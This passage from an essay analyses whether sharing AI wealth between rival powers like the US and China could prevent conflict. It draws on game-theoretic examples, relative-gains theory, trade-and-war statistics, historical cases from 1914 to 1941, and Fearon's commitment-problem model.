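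The damage a state would suffer by losing matters a great deal if it values resources logarithmically, and hardly at all if it cares only about its expected holdings. If the loser also forfeited nine-tenths of what it has now, the gamble's logarithmic value would drop from 1.5 to 1.0, but the state's expected holdings would still be about 501 units. Warnings about the destructiveness of war should therefore matter most to governments that were already inclined to settle.

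Real governments presumably care about both their standard of living and their position relative to rivals. If the logarithmic value and the share are both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a state prefers the gamble to a sure 100 once its share gets a little under 30% of the weight. Raising the sure offer to 300 raises that threshold to about 62%, and at 500 the state prefers the sure offer whatever the weights. The race models gave a similar result, in which only a near-equal split calmed the most hostile rivals.

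How much the payment matters to the state making it also depends on that state's preferences. If it would otherwise have kept everything, giving up 100 units lowers its own logarithmic value by about 1.5%, but cuts its lead over its rival from about a thousand to one to about nine to one. Giving up a tenth of the total would therefore be a trivial loss for a state that cares about its standard of living, but a very large one for a state that cares about its lead.

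### Solar systems and galaxies

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, gives an extreme version of the abundance argument. He calculates that if one person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, every living person could have 10 solar systems, enough to meet most personal needs many times over. He raises this as an objection to his own proposal to let foreigners buy shares in AI companies, since people may not need shares to benefit if AI creates that much wealth.

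He then gives several reasons not to rely on it. The resources might not be available, for example if other civilisations have claims to them, and nobody knows how charities, governments or generous billionaires would behave after such a transformation. Many actors also have positional preferences, meaning they want more than someone else has, such as wanting to be the world's leading power. A larger total doesn't satisfy these preferences, because only one actor can be first.

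Bostrom's remaining reservation is that even a government whose wants would be fully met might not find that prospect realistic enough beforehand to give up "desperate moves". A cabinet deciding this year whether to sabotage a rival's data centre is unlikely to be reassured by the prospect of galaxies. Bostrom thinks a stake people can already see, like a shareholding, might reassure them more. This weakens the third premise, because the people making the decision have to believe in the abundance before it arrives and see their share of it as certain.

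### How much the last few points are worth

Drexler's 2025 essay *Coercive Cooperation* assigns payoffs to great powers choosing between defence and domination. If both pursue security through defence, each gets +95. If one seeks domination while the other cooperates, the winner gets +100 and the loser −100. If both seek domination, either could get +100 or −100. The gap between 95 and 100 is small because Drexler assumes that material abundance has satisfied nearly every want.

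Because of the five-point difference, a state that was sure of its rival's cooperation would still do better by switching to domination. A state that expected its rival to seek domination would also do better by seeking it. Drexler therefore makes cooperation depend on mutual confidence, and he expects AI to help provide it by designing ways for each side to verify what the other is doing. On his numbers, a 5% chance of discovery would be enough to cancel the gain from a secret bid for domination, if discovery turned the bid into an even contest worth zero on average.

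The essay acknowledges in a note that the small gap may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of reclaiming national soil. If those joys made victory worth 200 instead of 100, the necessary chance of discovery would rise from 5% to 70%. The case for cooperation would then depend almost entirely on the quality of verification, with abundance adding very little.

### Why a partner's larger gain can be frightening

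Scholars of international relations have long disputed whether states pursue absolute gains or relative gains, meaning gains measured against a rival's. Realists, who explain politics between states mainly by power, hold that relative gains come first. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that even the prospect of large gains for both sides will not make them cooperate while each fears how the other will use its new capabilities. Joseph Grieco wrote in 1993 that states are "acutely sensitive to any erosion of their relative capabilities", because their security depends on those capabilities. An Open University course text quotes both.

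Both attribute this to insecurity rather than greed. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to look after its own survival. *The Relative Gains Problem*, a short teaching page from Game Theory 101, connects this to wealth by noting that a government can spend an economic surplus on schools and parks or on weapons. A state offered a very lopsided trade deal may prefer no trade, because the partner could later spend its larger surplus on arms.

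A state that accepts 100 of the 1,000 units of AI wealth becomes a hundred times richer, but it has 101 units to its rival's 901. If the rival spends 2% of its wealth on its armed forces, the poorer state can match it by spending 18% of its own, and its people will still live far better than they used to. If the rival spends 12%, the poorer state cannot match it even by spending everything it has. The poorer state's security therefore depends on how much its rival chooses to spend, however rich its own citizens have become.

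Waltz thought that states want only a limited amount of power. In his later essay *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, he treats power as a means, whereas Hans Morgenthau, an earlier realist, regarded it as an end in itself. Waltz argues that states run risks when they have too much power as well as when they have too little. This suggests that states could be satisfied with enough power to be secure. But in *Reckless States and Realism*, John Mearsheimer reads Waltz's theory as implying that states will aim to be somewhat more powerful than their potential rivals. Two rivals cannot both achieve this, even if each wants only a modest margin and however much power they have in total. Mearsheimer himself goes further and expects great powers to gain as much power as they can.

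### When the fear matters less

Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters less as the number of states grows.

An example, not taken from his paper, shows one reason. Suppose a state values a deal at its own gain plus twice the average change in its lead over other states. The deal gives it 1 unit and its partner 2. If the partner is the only other state, the lead falls by 1, so the deal is worth −1 and the state refuses. If there are ten other states, its lead over the partner falls by 1, but its lead over each of the other nine rises by 1. The average change is then +0.8, so the deal is worth 2.6 and the state accepts.

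This is less reassuring about AI than it seems. If the state puts 90% of the weight on its partner because only that partner could threaten it, the deal is worth −0.6 and the state refuses again, even with ten other states present. Snidal allowed that relative gains may shape cooperation when a few states are the most central, and only two countries now compete for the lead in AI. Under assumptions different from his, fear of relative losses can still obstruct cooperation as the number of states grows. Open University's *China and the USA* says that even many realists expect states to worry most about relative gains when facing a powerful and antagonistic rival. Washington could therefore share AI income freely with Brazil and still refuse to share it with China.

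Snidal also found that concern for relative gains has much less effect when states are not in a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that AI is not a prisoner's dilemma. They compare it to a stag hunt, in which hunters who work together catch a stag and a hunter alone can catch only a rabbit. Each hunter will stick with the stag as long as he expects the others to. In their comparison, the stag represents avoided accidents and commercial gains. They also point out that one country's use of an AI model does not stop another from using it.

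Yet the stag hunt can fail if each hunter also wants to catch more than the other. Say that a share of the stag is worth 4, a rabbit 3, and a failed stag hunt nothing. A hunter who subtracts half of the other's catch from his own values the shared stag at 2. He values deserting for a rabbit at 3, because the other hunter then catches nothing. If both hunters think this way, both desert. With these numbers, they desert whenever they subtract more than a quarter of the other's catch. Many countries can use the same AI model at once, as Babic and Wong say, but they cannot all have the military lead.

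The political scientist Robert Powell thought that both camps were arguing about which preferences to assume when they should have been explaining behaviour, according to *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024). Economists assume that firms maximise profit under both monopoly and competition, and attribute the difference in their conduct to the market. Likewise, Powell argued, states may always care about the same things and worry about a rival's gains only when their circumstances make those gains dangerous. The danger depends mostly on whether the rival could benefit from turning its gains into force. According to an essay on E-International Relations, this implies that cooperation is unlikely when states would lose little by fighting and feasible when they would lose enough to be deterred.

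The 2024 essay also warns about optimistic versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In its example, mutual defection costs each player 5 in every round and mutual cooperation costs 1, so over three rounds each cooperator loses 3 instead of 15. That comparison holds only if both players survive until the third round. If one can eliminate the other in the first round, the savings from later cooperation give neither player a reason to cooperate.

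### Whether AI income can be turned into force

On Powell's account, a government's reaction to a rival's AI income should depend on how easily the rival can turn it into a military threat. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a war between them would be devastating whichever is richer. A state that can destroy its attacker does not need to match the attacker's budget, so a fixed amount of weaponry may be enough for its security. If that remains true, both countries could tolerate even a very unequal division of AI income.

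However, AI income is easier to turn into military power than most income. Bostrom notes that AGI not designed for war could still plan operations, run drones, speed up weapons research and conduct cyberattacks. He also expects any sufficiently large gap in economic development to produce a gap in military power. Money from selling shoes can pay for missiles after a delay, but a data centre that earns money from drug research could work on weapons the next day. And if AI ever allowed one side to disable the other's nuclear forces, the stronger side would lose less by fighting, which is Powell's condition for relative gains to matter.

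Drexler thinks this problem has a solution. He holds that one actor's resources need not threaten another, because AI could mass-produce defensive weapons and verification systems that make aggression fail. He bases this on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that states can escape an arms race more easily when defence has the advantage and when they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If Drexler is right, states could have enough security, and the abundance case would hold. But his argument rests largely on the principle that advanced AI, "properly positioned, can thwart anything", and that principle also applies to thwarting a defence. He does not show that a country with a tenth of its rival's resources could keep its defences ahead.

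### Aims that money does not buy

Babic and Wong report that Trump declared in July 2025 that America had started the AI race and would win it. He did not define winning, but his later refusal to open American AI to China while the United States was leading suggests that he valued the lead itself. Bessent described the lead as protection against dangerous Chinese models. Neither man was describing a financial goal, so a larger share of AI profits would not obviously satisfy either aim.

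Chinese statements focus more on ending restrictions, as in the September summit's line about not guarding against each other. Beijing Review's article on the summit lists technological sovereignty, along with economic development and national security, among the reasons competition will not soften. A government that wants technological sovereignty wants to run its economy without a rival's permission. Income from an American company does not give it that ability and may increase the dependence it is trying to escape.

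Public language about winning is weak evidence of what governments want, because it also serves domestic purposes. Beijing Review, which has its own reasons for saying so, points out that OpenAI called AI a race the United States "can and must win" while arguing for infrastructure and favourable policy. Governments' decisions are better evidence. In December 2025 Trump announced that the United States would allow exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in return for 25% of the sales. Senator Elizabeth Warren and others accused him of "selling out" national security. A government concerned only with relative capability would have refused to sell. If Bessent was right that China then ordered few of the chips because it was building its own supply, Washington gave up some of its relative position for money, and Beijing passed up capability it could have bought so that it could become more autonomous.

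It is reasonable for a state to want autonomy when a supplier can withdraw access. Babic and Wong note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, excluded Chinese users from the company's GPT models, whereas anyone who has downloaded DeepSeek's models can keep running them. Bostrom thinks China might pursue its own AGI even if it were heavily invested in American companies and trusted Washington to respect its shares, because it could still lose access to the most advanced systems. He thinks the prospect of sharing in the profits might reduce the urgency or scale of such a project, but is "certainly not enough" at present to make a rival abandon it. He can imagine it being enough only in special circumstances, such as overwhelming evidence that racing carried an extreme risk of extinction.

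Status is harder to share than autonomy, because only one country can be first, while many can be self-sufficient. Drexler suggests that everyone could keep their relative position while becoming vastly richer. This offers much less to a state that expects to rise than to one already at the top, because the rising state would have to give up the higher rank it expects. In his 2024 essay, Drexler admits that abundance only partly softens the desire for status and that the desire for power over others "remains problematic".

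Governments may also want to spread their political system or recover territory they consider theirs. Drexler said in 2018 that in a future of great abundance, fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd. That may be true of the fish and gas, but a government that claims an island as part of the nation does not want it mainly for the income. If the government's income grew a thousandfold, it would also have a thousand times as much to spend on taking the island.

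## Whether trade and investment ties have prevented wars

Sharing AI's gains with a rival would apply an old idea, that economic ties prevent war. Montesquieu argued in the eighteenth century that trade makes nations dependent on each other and so keeps the peace. Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state from 1933 to 1944, thought lasting peace was inseparable from free and equal trade. During his tenure, the United States cut off Japan's oil, and about four months later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

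No great power has yet received a share of a rival's AI income, so there is no direct evidence of how one would react. The closest evidence is the record of trade and investment between past rivals.

### How economic ties might restrain a government

The simplest mechanism is that war interrupts commerce, so a government whose country has more commerce to lose has more reason to settle. *Trade in the shadow of war* (Thoenig, 2024) reports estimates by the economists Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor that between 1870 and 1997 war cut trade between enemies by 85% and their trade with neutral countries by 12%, and that trade took about ten years to recover. Glick and Taylor also calculated that lost trade added roughly a third to what the Second World War cost the average belligerent.

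Trade and investment also give some people a reason to want peace, such as exporters, bankers and workers in factories that use foreign parts. These people can help prevent war only if their government listens to them. Trade also gives others a reason to want worse relations. A steelmaker undercut by foreign competitors, for example, may welcome a dispute with those competitors' government.

Economic ties may also help prevent wars by giving governments information about each other's resolve. Governments sometimes fight because neither can tell whether the other is bluffing. A government that lets its stock market fall, or gives up profitable trade, shows that it is serious without moving troops. *Investing in the Peace*, an article on capital markets and conflict, treats such costly signals as the main way in which economic ties prevent violence. It argues that the fear of losing commerce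 may deter minor contests but usually fails to prevent militarised disputes. A government that knows its rival fears war can demand more from it, so that fear may change the terms of a settlement without making one more likely.

Finally, conquest may be unprofitable. If a country's wealth consists of skills, credit and relationships with suppliers, an invader captures the buildings but loses most of what made them valuable. This would discourage invasion even if the two countries had never traded.

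### Trade and disputes in the statistics

Most statistical studies use yearly data on pairs of countries to test whether pairs with closer ties had fewer militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Few disputes become wars, which researchers usually define as conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

Oneal and Russett (1999), in *The Kantian Peace*, examined the years 1885 to 1992 and concluded that trade, democracy and shared membership of international organisations all reduce disputes between countries. For each pair, they calculated each country's trade with the other as a share of its own economy, and used the lower figure as the measure of dependence. Oneal and Russett's *Causes of Peace* (2001) estimates that two countries that both depend on their trade with each other are 43% less likely than a typical pair to have a dispute in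 a given year, with other factors held constant. Greater democracy lowers the probability by 33%, and trade, democracy and shared memberships together lower it by 71%.

The dispute data exclude covert operations, so a hidden attack on a rival's data centres would not have counted as a dispute. Most of the pairs of countries that fought in Korea and Vietnam are also missing, because Oneal and Russett lacked figures for their trade or national income. They think including these pairs would have strengthened their conclusion, since most of them did not trade with each other.

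In *Economic Interdependence*, Barbieri (1996) found nearly the opposite for 1870 to 1938. Her data cover 14,341 yearly observations of pairs of countries, with 270 disputes and 14 wars. Low or moderate trade ties made disputes less likely, but extensive ties made them more likely. She found no effect on wars, though with only 14 wars, even a fairly large effect would have been hard to detect.

Part of the disagreement is about measurement. Barbieri measured how much of a country's foreign trade went to one partner. By her measure, a country that does 60% of its trade with a neighbour depends heavily on that neighbour. But if trade is only 5% of the country's economy, a war between them would cut off trade worth 3% of its income. Russett and Oneal (1999), in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, reran the critics' tests on data from 1950 to 1992 and concluded that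 trade still reduces conflict. *The Kantian Peace* covers most of Barbieri's period, but has trade figures for only 61% of the pairs of countries before the Second World War.

Erik Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) shifted attention from trade to capital flows. He counted government restrictions on foreign exchange and capital movements from 1950 to 1992, and found fewer disputes between countries with open markets. Once he controlled for open markets, economic development and similar foreign policies, democracy no longer had a clear effect. But his measure doesn't capture how much two countries had invested in each other, so a country could count as open even if its main rival owned almost nothing there.

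### Trade with everyone else

Two countries can each trade a great deal and still have little to lose by fighting each other. *Make Trade not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, working paper 2007, published 2008) distinguishes trade between two countries from their trade with the rest of the world. In its model, two governments bargain, and each knows more than the other about how it would fare in a war. Both exaggerate their prospects to win concessions, which sometimes leads to war. They settle more often when their combined losses from war would be larger. Trade with each other increases those losses, while trade with other countries reduces them, because each can buy elsewhere what it bought from the other.

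They tested this on disputes between 1950 and 2000, using trade figures from four years earlier and controls for alliances, political regimes, past conflicts and much else. Then they calculated how likely a dispute would have been in 2000 if trade had stayed at its 1970 level:

| Distance between the countries | Actual trade in 2000 | Trade with each other as in 1970 | Trade with others as in 1970 | Both as in 1970 |
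|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 km | 3.31% | 4.63% | 1.93% | 2.74% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 km | 1.32% | 1.71% | 1.01% | 1.21% |
| 2,000 to 5,000 km | 0.24% | 0.36% | 0.13% | 0.16% |
| Over 5,000 km | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Thirty years of globalisation raised the yearly probability of a dispute between close neighbours by about a fifth, from 2.74% to 3.31%. Martin and colleagues add that trade with many countries should make a global war less likely, because such a war would interrupt all of that trade.

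These effects are large only where countries have borders, minorities or resources to quarrel over. The United States and China belong in the bottom row, where disputes are too rare for the differences to mean much, although American forces operate near China, and Taiwan is less than 200 km from the Chinese coast. The finding about trade with others is also disputed. Lee and Pyun (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Free Trade and Peace*, 2019) studied 243,225 observations from the same fifty years and found that both kinds of trade promote peace. They also found that openness to the world as a whole promotes peace more between countries that are far apart.

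### Peace also causes trade

All of these studies have trouble showing that trade causes peace. Companies avoid building factories in a country that their own may soon be fighting, and governments restrict sales to likely enemies. Peaceful pairs of countries would therefore trade more even if trade did nothing to prevent war. Distance also complicates the comparison, because neighbours both trade more and fight more.

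In *Causes of Peace*, Oneal and Russett tested whether past trade between two countries helps predict their disputes, after accounting for their history of disputes. They found that it does. Their earlier work had also found that a dispute reduced trade by only 8%, so they concluded that the effect of trade on peace is real. But this test shows only which came first. If business leaders see trouble coming and leave early, trade will fall before the dispute without causing it. Martin and colleagues found signs of this in some of their estimates but not in others. In the estimates with such signs, trade was already below normal three years before a conflict.

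Other attempts to separate cause from effect have given results that change with the method. In 1998, Nathaniel Beck and colleagues controlled for the number of years since two countries' last dispute, and the effect of trade disappeared. Oneal and Russett object that trade may be one reason those years were peaceful, so the control would remove part of trade's effect. When Martin and colleagues compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, the benefit of trade between the two also disappeared. It returned when they examined changes in trade that had outside causes, such as the tariff preferences Europe gave to poor countries. That test had to exclude the United States, Japan and the members of the European Union, so it provides little evidence about great powers. Studies that estimate the effects of trade and conflict on each other at the same time also disagree. Some found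 that conflict reduces trade but trade does not reduce conflict. A reanalysis of the same data, which accounted for the countries' sizes and the distance between them, found that trade does reduce conflict.

In Ukraine, conflict with Russia cut trade, which left less trade to discourage the next conflict. Russia's share of Ukraine's exports fell from 25.7% in 2012 to 9.9% in 2016, after the fighting of 2014. Thoenig estimates that a full war with Russia would have reduced Ukraine's consumption by 18% in the mid-1990s but only about 9% in 2018. His model still gave the two countries a 94% chance of settling a dispute peacefully in 2018, four years before Russia's full-scale invasion.

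Trade between two countries probably lowers their risk of a dispute, but nobody has reliably measured by how much. There is much less evidence that it prevents wars between great powers, because there have been few such wars to study.

### Expected trade, and Japan in 1941

The results may be inconsistent partly because researchers measure this year's trade, while governments also think about trade over the next decade. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that dependence makes a state peaceful if it expects trade to continue and aggressive if it expects to lose access. He examined 40 episodes among major powers because trade statistics reveal little about expectations.

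Suppose that, for some state, open trade is worth 10, being cut off is worth −10, and a war to seize what it needs is worth −2. (These figures are illustrative, not Copeland's.) If the state thinks trade has a 90% chance of continuing, peace is worth 8 to it. If that chance falls below 40%, peace is worth less than war, even if current trade has not changed. For a state with only 1 to gain or lose from trade, peace is never worth less than −1, so it does not fight for access even if it is certain of being cut off. Dependence therefore makes a state more peaceful when it expects trade to continue and more dangerous when it expects to be cut off, and a study that averaged the two cases might find no effect.

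Japan is Copeland's clearest example. It bought roughly four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In 1940 Washington began to restrict exports of aviation fuel and scrap metal, and in July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, it froze Japanese assets. American officials then refused to release the money for oil, which turned the freeze into an embargo. The Japanese navy had reserves for perhaps two years. Japan's leaders chose to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies and attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering.

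Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, while it could still buy American oil. This weakens the argument a liberal might make that trade restrained Japan until Washington stopped it. The embargo was a response to Japan's expansion, and Japan could probably have recovered the trade by giving up much of what it had conquered. Trade expectations help to explain why Japan attacked in December 1941 and why it headed south, but they do less to explain why its government preferred a war it might well lose to withdrawing from China.

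### Britain and Germany before 1914

Britain was Germany's largest export market when the two went to war in 1914, and many people take this as proof that commerce cannot keep the peace. They usually criticize Norman Angell, an English journalist whose book *The Great Illusion* (1910) became famous for supposedly claiming that war had become impossible.

Angell had argued that war would not pay. If a German army looted the Bank of England, he reasoned, the collapse of credit in London would ruin German banks and merchants as well. Investors paid more for the bonds of weak Belgium than for those of powerful Germany, which suggested that they did not think armies made a country rich. The "illusion" of his title was the belief that conquest brings wealth, and he campaigned against it because he thought governments that held it might well go to war.

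The First World War was compatible with that argument, since it impoverished most of the victors. But it refuted the hope that governments would act on the argument once they had heard it explained. Later evidence counts against Angell's economics. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Peter Liberman found that ruthless occupiers, above all Nazi Germany, extracted a great deal from modern industrial economies.

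In 1914, the people with most to lose from a war tried to stop it. According to David Lloyd George, the governor of the Bank of England begged him to keep Britain out. Such pleas came late and could not outweigh the cabinet's fear that Germany would defeat France.

Gartzke and Lupu (2012) argue in *Trading on Preconceptions* that the outbreak of war in 1914 was not a failure of interdependence. Economic ties were dense in western Europe but thin in the east, where crises regularly turned violent. As the crises multiplied, the western powers strengthened their commitments to eastern allies to make them credible, which gave control over peace and war to the states with the least to lose economically. On this account, Britain and Germany fought because an ally's quarrel drew them in, not because of a dispute between them.

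That fits the way the war began, in a dispute between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. It is less comforting than Gartzke and Lupu intend, because it means a tie between two powers protects them only from wars that start in their own disputes. The United States and China could own large parts of each other's economies and still fight over Taiwan or the Philippines.

### The Coal and Steel Community

France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1945. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed that they place their coal and steel under a common authority, which he said would make war between them "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Arms production depended on coal and steel, and French mills needed coal from the Ruhr. Six countries signed a treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951, and it began work the following year.

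Companies kept their mines and mills, but the Community's High Authority could demand information from them, send inspectors, forbid subsidies and fine companies that broke the rules. It could also divide up supplies in a serious shortage and impose production quotas in a slump. Its members were not allowed to take instructions from any government. A country that wanted to rearm in secret would have had to hide the steel from officials who monitored production.

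France and Germany have not fought since, but the Community was not the only reason. The Allies had defeated and divided Germany, American troops were stationed there, and both countries feared the Soviet Union. Those conditions probably did more than the treaty to prevent a war in the 1950s. The Community did let German industry recover without alarming France, which trade alone had failed to do before 1914.

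The cases differ mainly in who could stop the flow of goods and what each side could see of the other. Anglo-German trade was private, either government could halt it in a day, and it did not limit either country's army or navy. Japan's dependence was almost entirely one-sided, and the country it feared most controlled its supplies. In the Coal and Steel Community, members could inspect and influence the industries that would have armed a rival, and a stronger power backed the arrangement. These features set the Community apart more than shared income did.

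### When a state uses dependence as a weapon

The oil embargo of 1941 was an early case of what Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call "weaponized interdependence", in a 2019 article with that title. They argue that as global networks grow, payments, data and specialised parts come to pass through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and officials able to use it, gains two kinds of power. It can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or deny others access, which they call the chokepoint effect. Iran experienced the chokepoint effect in 2012, when SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international payments, disconnected Iranian banks under European and American pressure.

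Whether trade discourages war depends partly on how evenly the losses from a break in ties would fall. Two countries that would lose about equally share a reason to avoid one. But if one side controls the hub of the trade network, it can threaten a break while losing little itself, which gives the other side a reason to end its dependence before the threat comes.

Advanced AI chips are the clearest American chokepoint. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, but they rely on American designs, software and equipment. This gives the US government legal grounds to decide who may buy them and, under the rules of November 2026, who may rent them abroad. A company that runs a powerful model on its own servers also has something like a panopticon, because it can see what foreign customers ask the model to do.

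China's chokepoint is rare earth refining, and it does about nine-tenths of the world's total. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks some carmakers had to halt production for lack of magnets. Washington and Beijing then both eased restrictions. In October China announced much broader controls that covered products made abroad with Chinese materials. It suspended them for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month.

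This looks like deterrence, in which each side relented because the other could hurt it. But both sides have also tried to become less vulnerable. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and China has been building its own chip supply. *Recent Evolutions in the Global Trade System* (Airaudo, de Soyres and colleagues, 2025) attributes the realignment of world trade mainly to technological competition. If so, rivalry is changing trade ties faster than those ties are easing it.

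### What decoupling might cost in security

Buying less from a rival makes a country safer if war comes, but may also make war more likely. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, apply a model of trade and diplomacy to the United States and China and find that decoupling can raise the risk of escalation because it weakens both sides' incentives for restraint. According to VoxTalks' *The Safety Paradox*, Méjean estimates that a 20-percentage-point increase in American tariffs on China, roughly that of Trump's first term, raises the probability of war by 2%.

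Thoenig's simpler model from 2024 shows where such results come from. Let B be the share of spending that goes on imports from the rival, added up over both countries, and M the same for imports from everyone else. The joint cost of a major war, as a share of consumption, is approximately

C = 0.16 + 0.461B − 0.054M.

The 0.16 represents war damage of 8% to each country. The second term is the trade they would lose with each other, and the third reflects how imports from elsewhere reduce the damage. The probability that a dispute ends peacefully is (C/0.163)², capped at 1, where 0.163 represents how uncertain each side is about the other's prospects in a war.

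Thoenig's figures for China and the United States in 2018 are B = 8.6% and M = 37.8%, which make the joint cost 17.9% and a peaceful outcome certain. The other rows of this table apply his formula to hypothetical cases:

| US–China imports | Joint cost of war | Chance of settling a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2018 | 17.9% | 100% |
| Half replaced by imports from other countries | 15.7% | 93% |
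| All replaced by imports from other countries | 13.5% | 69% |
| All replaced by home production | 14.0% | 73% |

In this model, reducing trade modestly does little harm, but ending it does a great deal. However, Thoenig assumes that neither government has a political preference for peace or war, and he sets the level of uncertainty to fit the spread of war costs across all pairs of countries. The 8% damage figure also comes from past wars, which involved no nuclear exchange. If the expected damage were 30% for each country, both would settle every dispute whether they traded or not, so trade can make a difference only when governments think a war would stay limited.

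In the model, when dependence is unequal, the country that would lose more from a war makes concessions to keep the peace, equal to half the difference between the two countries' losses. For 2018, those losses were 10% of consumption for the United States and 7.9% for China, so the United States would have conceded about 1.1%. This is the same leverage that Farrell and Newman describe, and a government that resents making such concessions may decouple even if that makes war more likely.

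### Taiwan

TSMC's factories in Taiwan give the United States and China a reason to avoid a war over the island, an effect some people call Taiwan's "silicon shield". Export controls weaken China's reason, because the fewer advanced chips it can buy from TSMC, the less it loses if the factories stop. America's reason may also weaken as production moves to the United States. In March 2025 TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona, on top of the $65 billion it had already planned.

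Copeland's theory suggests a comparison between China today and Japan in 1941, since a rival is restricting China's access to a vital supply and the main source is within reach of Chinese forces. But Japan could pump oil from captured wells, whereas China could not run TSMC's factories for long without Dutch and Japanese machines, foreign software and the engineers who know the processes. Angell's argument therefore holds better for a chip factory than it did for most property that armies have seized. Advanced chips are also easier to do without than oil was, because a country with older chips can still run its economy and train capable models.

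The greater danger is an attack meant to deny Taiwan's chip factories to a rival, rather than to capture them. A government that cares about its position relative to a rival could gain from a war that destroyed the factories if the rival depended on them more. On that reasoning, American dependence on Taiwan makes the island a more attractive target for China as American AI gets further ahead, and factories in Arizona reduce the incentive to attack.

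### From trading with a rival to owning part of its AI companies

When war stops trade, both sides lose, but a government that seizes shares its rival owns gains what the rival loses. In Thoenig's model, the chance of a settlement depends on the two countries' combined losses, so shares that the host would confiscate do not affect it. They do affect who makes the concessions. If China owned American AI shares worth 1% of its consumption, the prospect of losing them would increase what it had to concede by the same amount. Even if war destroyed the companies, foreign ownership would change who bore the loss but not the total.

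Shares could still restrain a government that is deciding on its own whether to attack, because it counts only its own losses. A state with a large stake in a rival's data centres would damage its own property by sabotaging them. Shares therefore have an advantage over trade in discouraging sabotage, one of the dangers that AI raises, but the advantage is small if the state sees those data centres as a threat to its survival.

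The findings on capital markets apply only partly here. Signals work when many investors can sell and everyone can watch the price, which would be possible if private buyers held exchange-traded shares. A stake held by a state investment fund would provide much less information. It would also create no independent lobby for peace, because the government would own it.

Copeland's point about expectations applies fully to foreign shareholdings in AI companies. The July 1941 order froze Japan's money before it stopped Japan's oil, and a foreign shareholder would depend on the host government's goodwill in the same way. But losing dividends would be less alarming than losing oil or magnets, because factories can keep running without dividends. A rival that owned shares would therefore have less reason to strike pre-emptively over a threatened cut-off than one whose industries ran on rented American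 models.

Of these precedents, the European Coal and Steel Community is the hardest to reproduce through shareholdings. It reassured France because officials could inspect German steel and influence its use. An ordinary minority shareholder in an AI company can't inspect the company's systems or influence their use, but does receive a share of its profits, including profits from systems that the shareholder's government fears.

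## Why a fast shift in power can cause war even when gains could be shared

A government that owns shares in a rival's AI companies has a claim on future profits, but the rival can cancel that claim once it is strong enough not to fear the consequences. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would like a bargain, but it fails because one of them will later be able, and tempted, to break it. This problem could lead a state to attack a rival that is offering it money, even if it wants the money and expects there to be plenty.

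### War as a failure to bargain

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war wastes resources. Suppose two evenly matched states dispute territory worth 100, and fighting would cost each of them 10. Each expects 40 from a war, so both prefer any split that gives each side between 40 and 60. The cost of fighting creates a range like this however unequal the states are. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why a side that expected to gain from fighting couldn't get as much by negotiating.

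Fearon finds two explanations convincing. One, also part of the models of trade and war, is that governments hide or exaggerate their strength. In February 1904 Japan's chief of staff thought his country had an even chance of beating Russia if it attacked at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan could not correct them, because they would not have believed a boast, and explaining the war plan would have helped them defeat the attack.

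AI may make this problem worse. Satellites can reveal the size of a data centre, but as the essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out, outsiders have a much harder time telling which algorithms are running there. Public estimates already conflict. In September 2026, Trump put the American lead at a year or more. A month earlier, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) had rated China level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models. If Washington bargains on the first estimate and Beijing on the second, each will think the other is asking too much.

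Fearon's other explanation is the commitment problem, which can cause war even between governments that know everything about each other. In 1914 German leaders worried that Russia's growing army would soon let it push harder against Austria-Hungary in the Balkans. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. A state in Germany's position fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, but he thinks it made them much more willing to risk war.

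### A two-period example

In a simplified version of Fearon's model, with invented numbers, a declining state and a rising state divide a prize worth 1 now and G later. If they fight now, the winner takes the prize in both periods. The declining state would win a war with probability p now, but only p − d later. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by c in either period.

A war now is worth p(1 + G) − c to the declining state. To prevent it, the rising state can hand over everything it has today, which is worth 1. Later, however, it will offer only enough to stop the declining state from fighting at that point, which is (p − d)G − c, or nothing if that figure is negative. Provided it isn't, the declining state attacks now if

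p(1 + G) − c > 1 + (p − d)G − c, which simplifies to p + dG > 1.

With p = 0.6, d = 0.5, c = 0.1 and G = 1, war is worth 1.1 to the declining state and peace only 1.0, so it attacks even though its rival has offered it all of today's prize.

Both states could do better than war, from which the rising state expects only 0.7. If the rising state could guarantee its rival 0.2 in the second period, peace would be worth 1.2 to the declining state and 0.8 to itself. But by the second period, the declining state would have only a 10% chance of winning a war, so fighting would be worth nothing to it after costs. The rising state could then keep the 0.2 without risk, so its promise prevents the war only if it can't go back on it.

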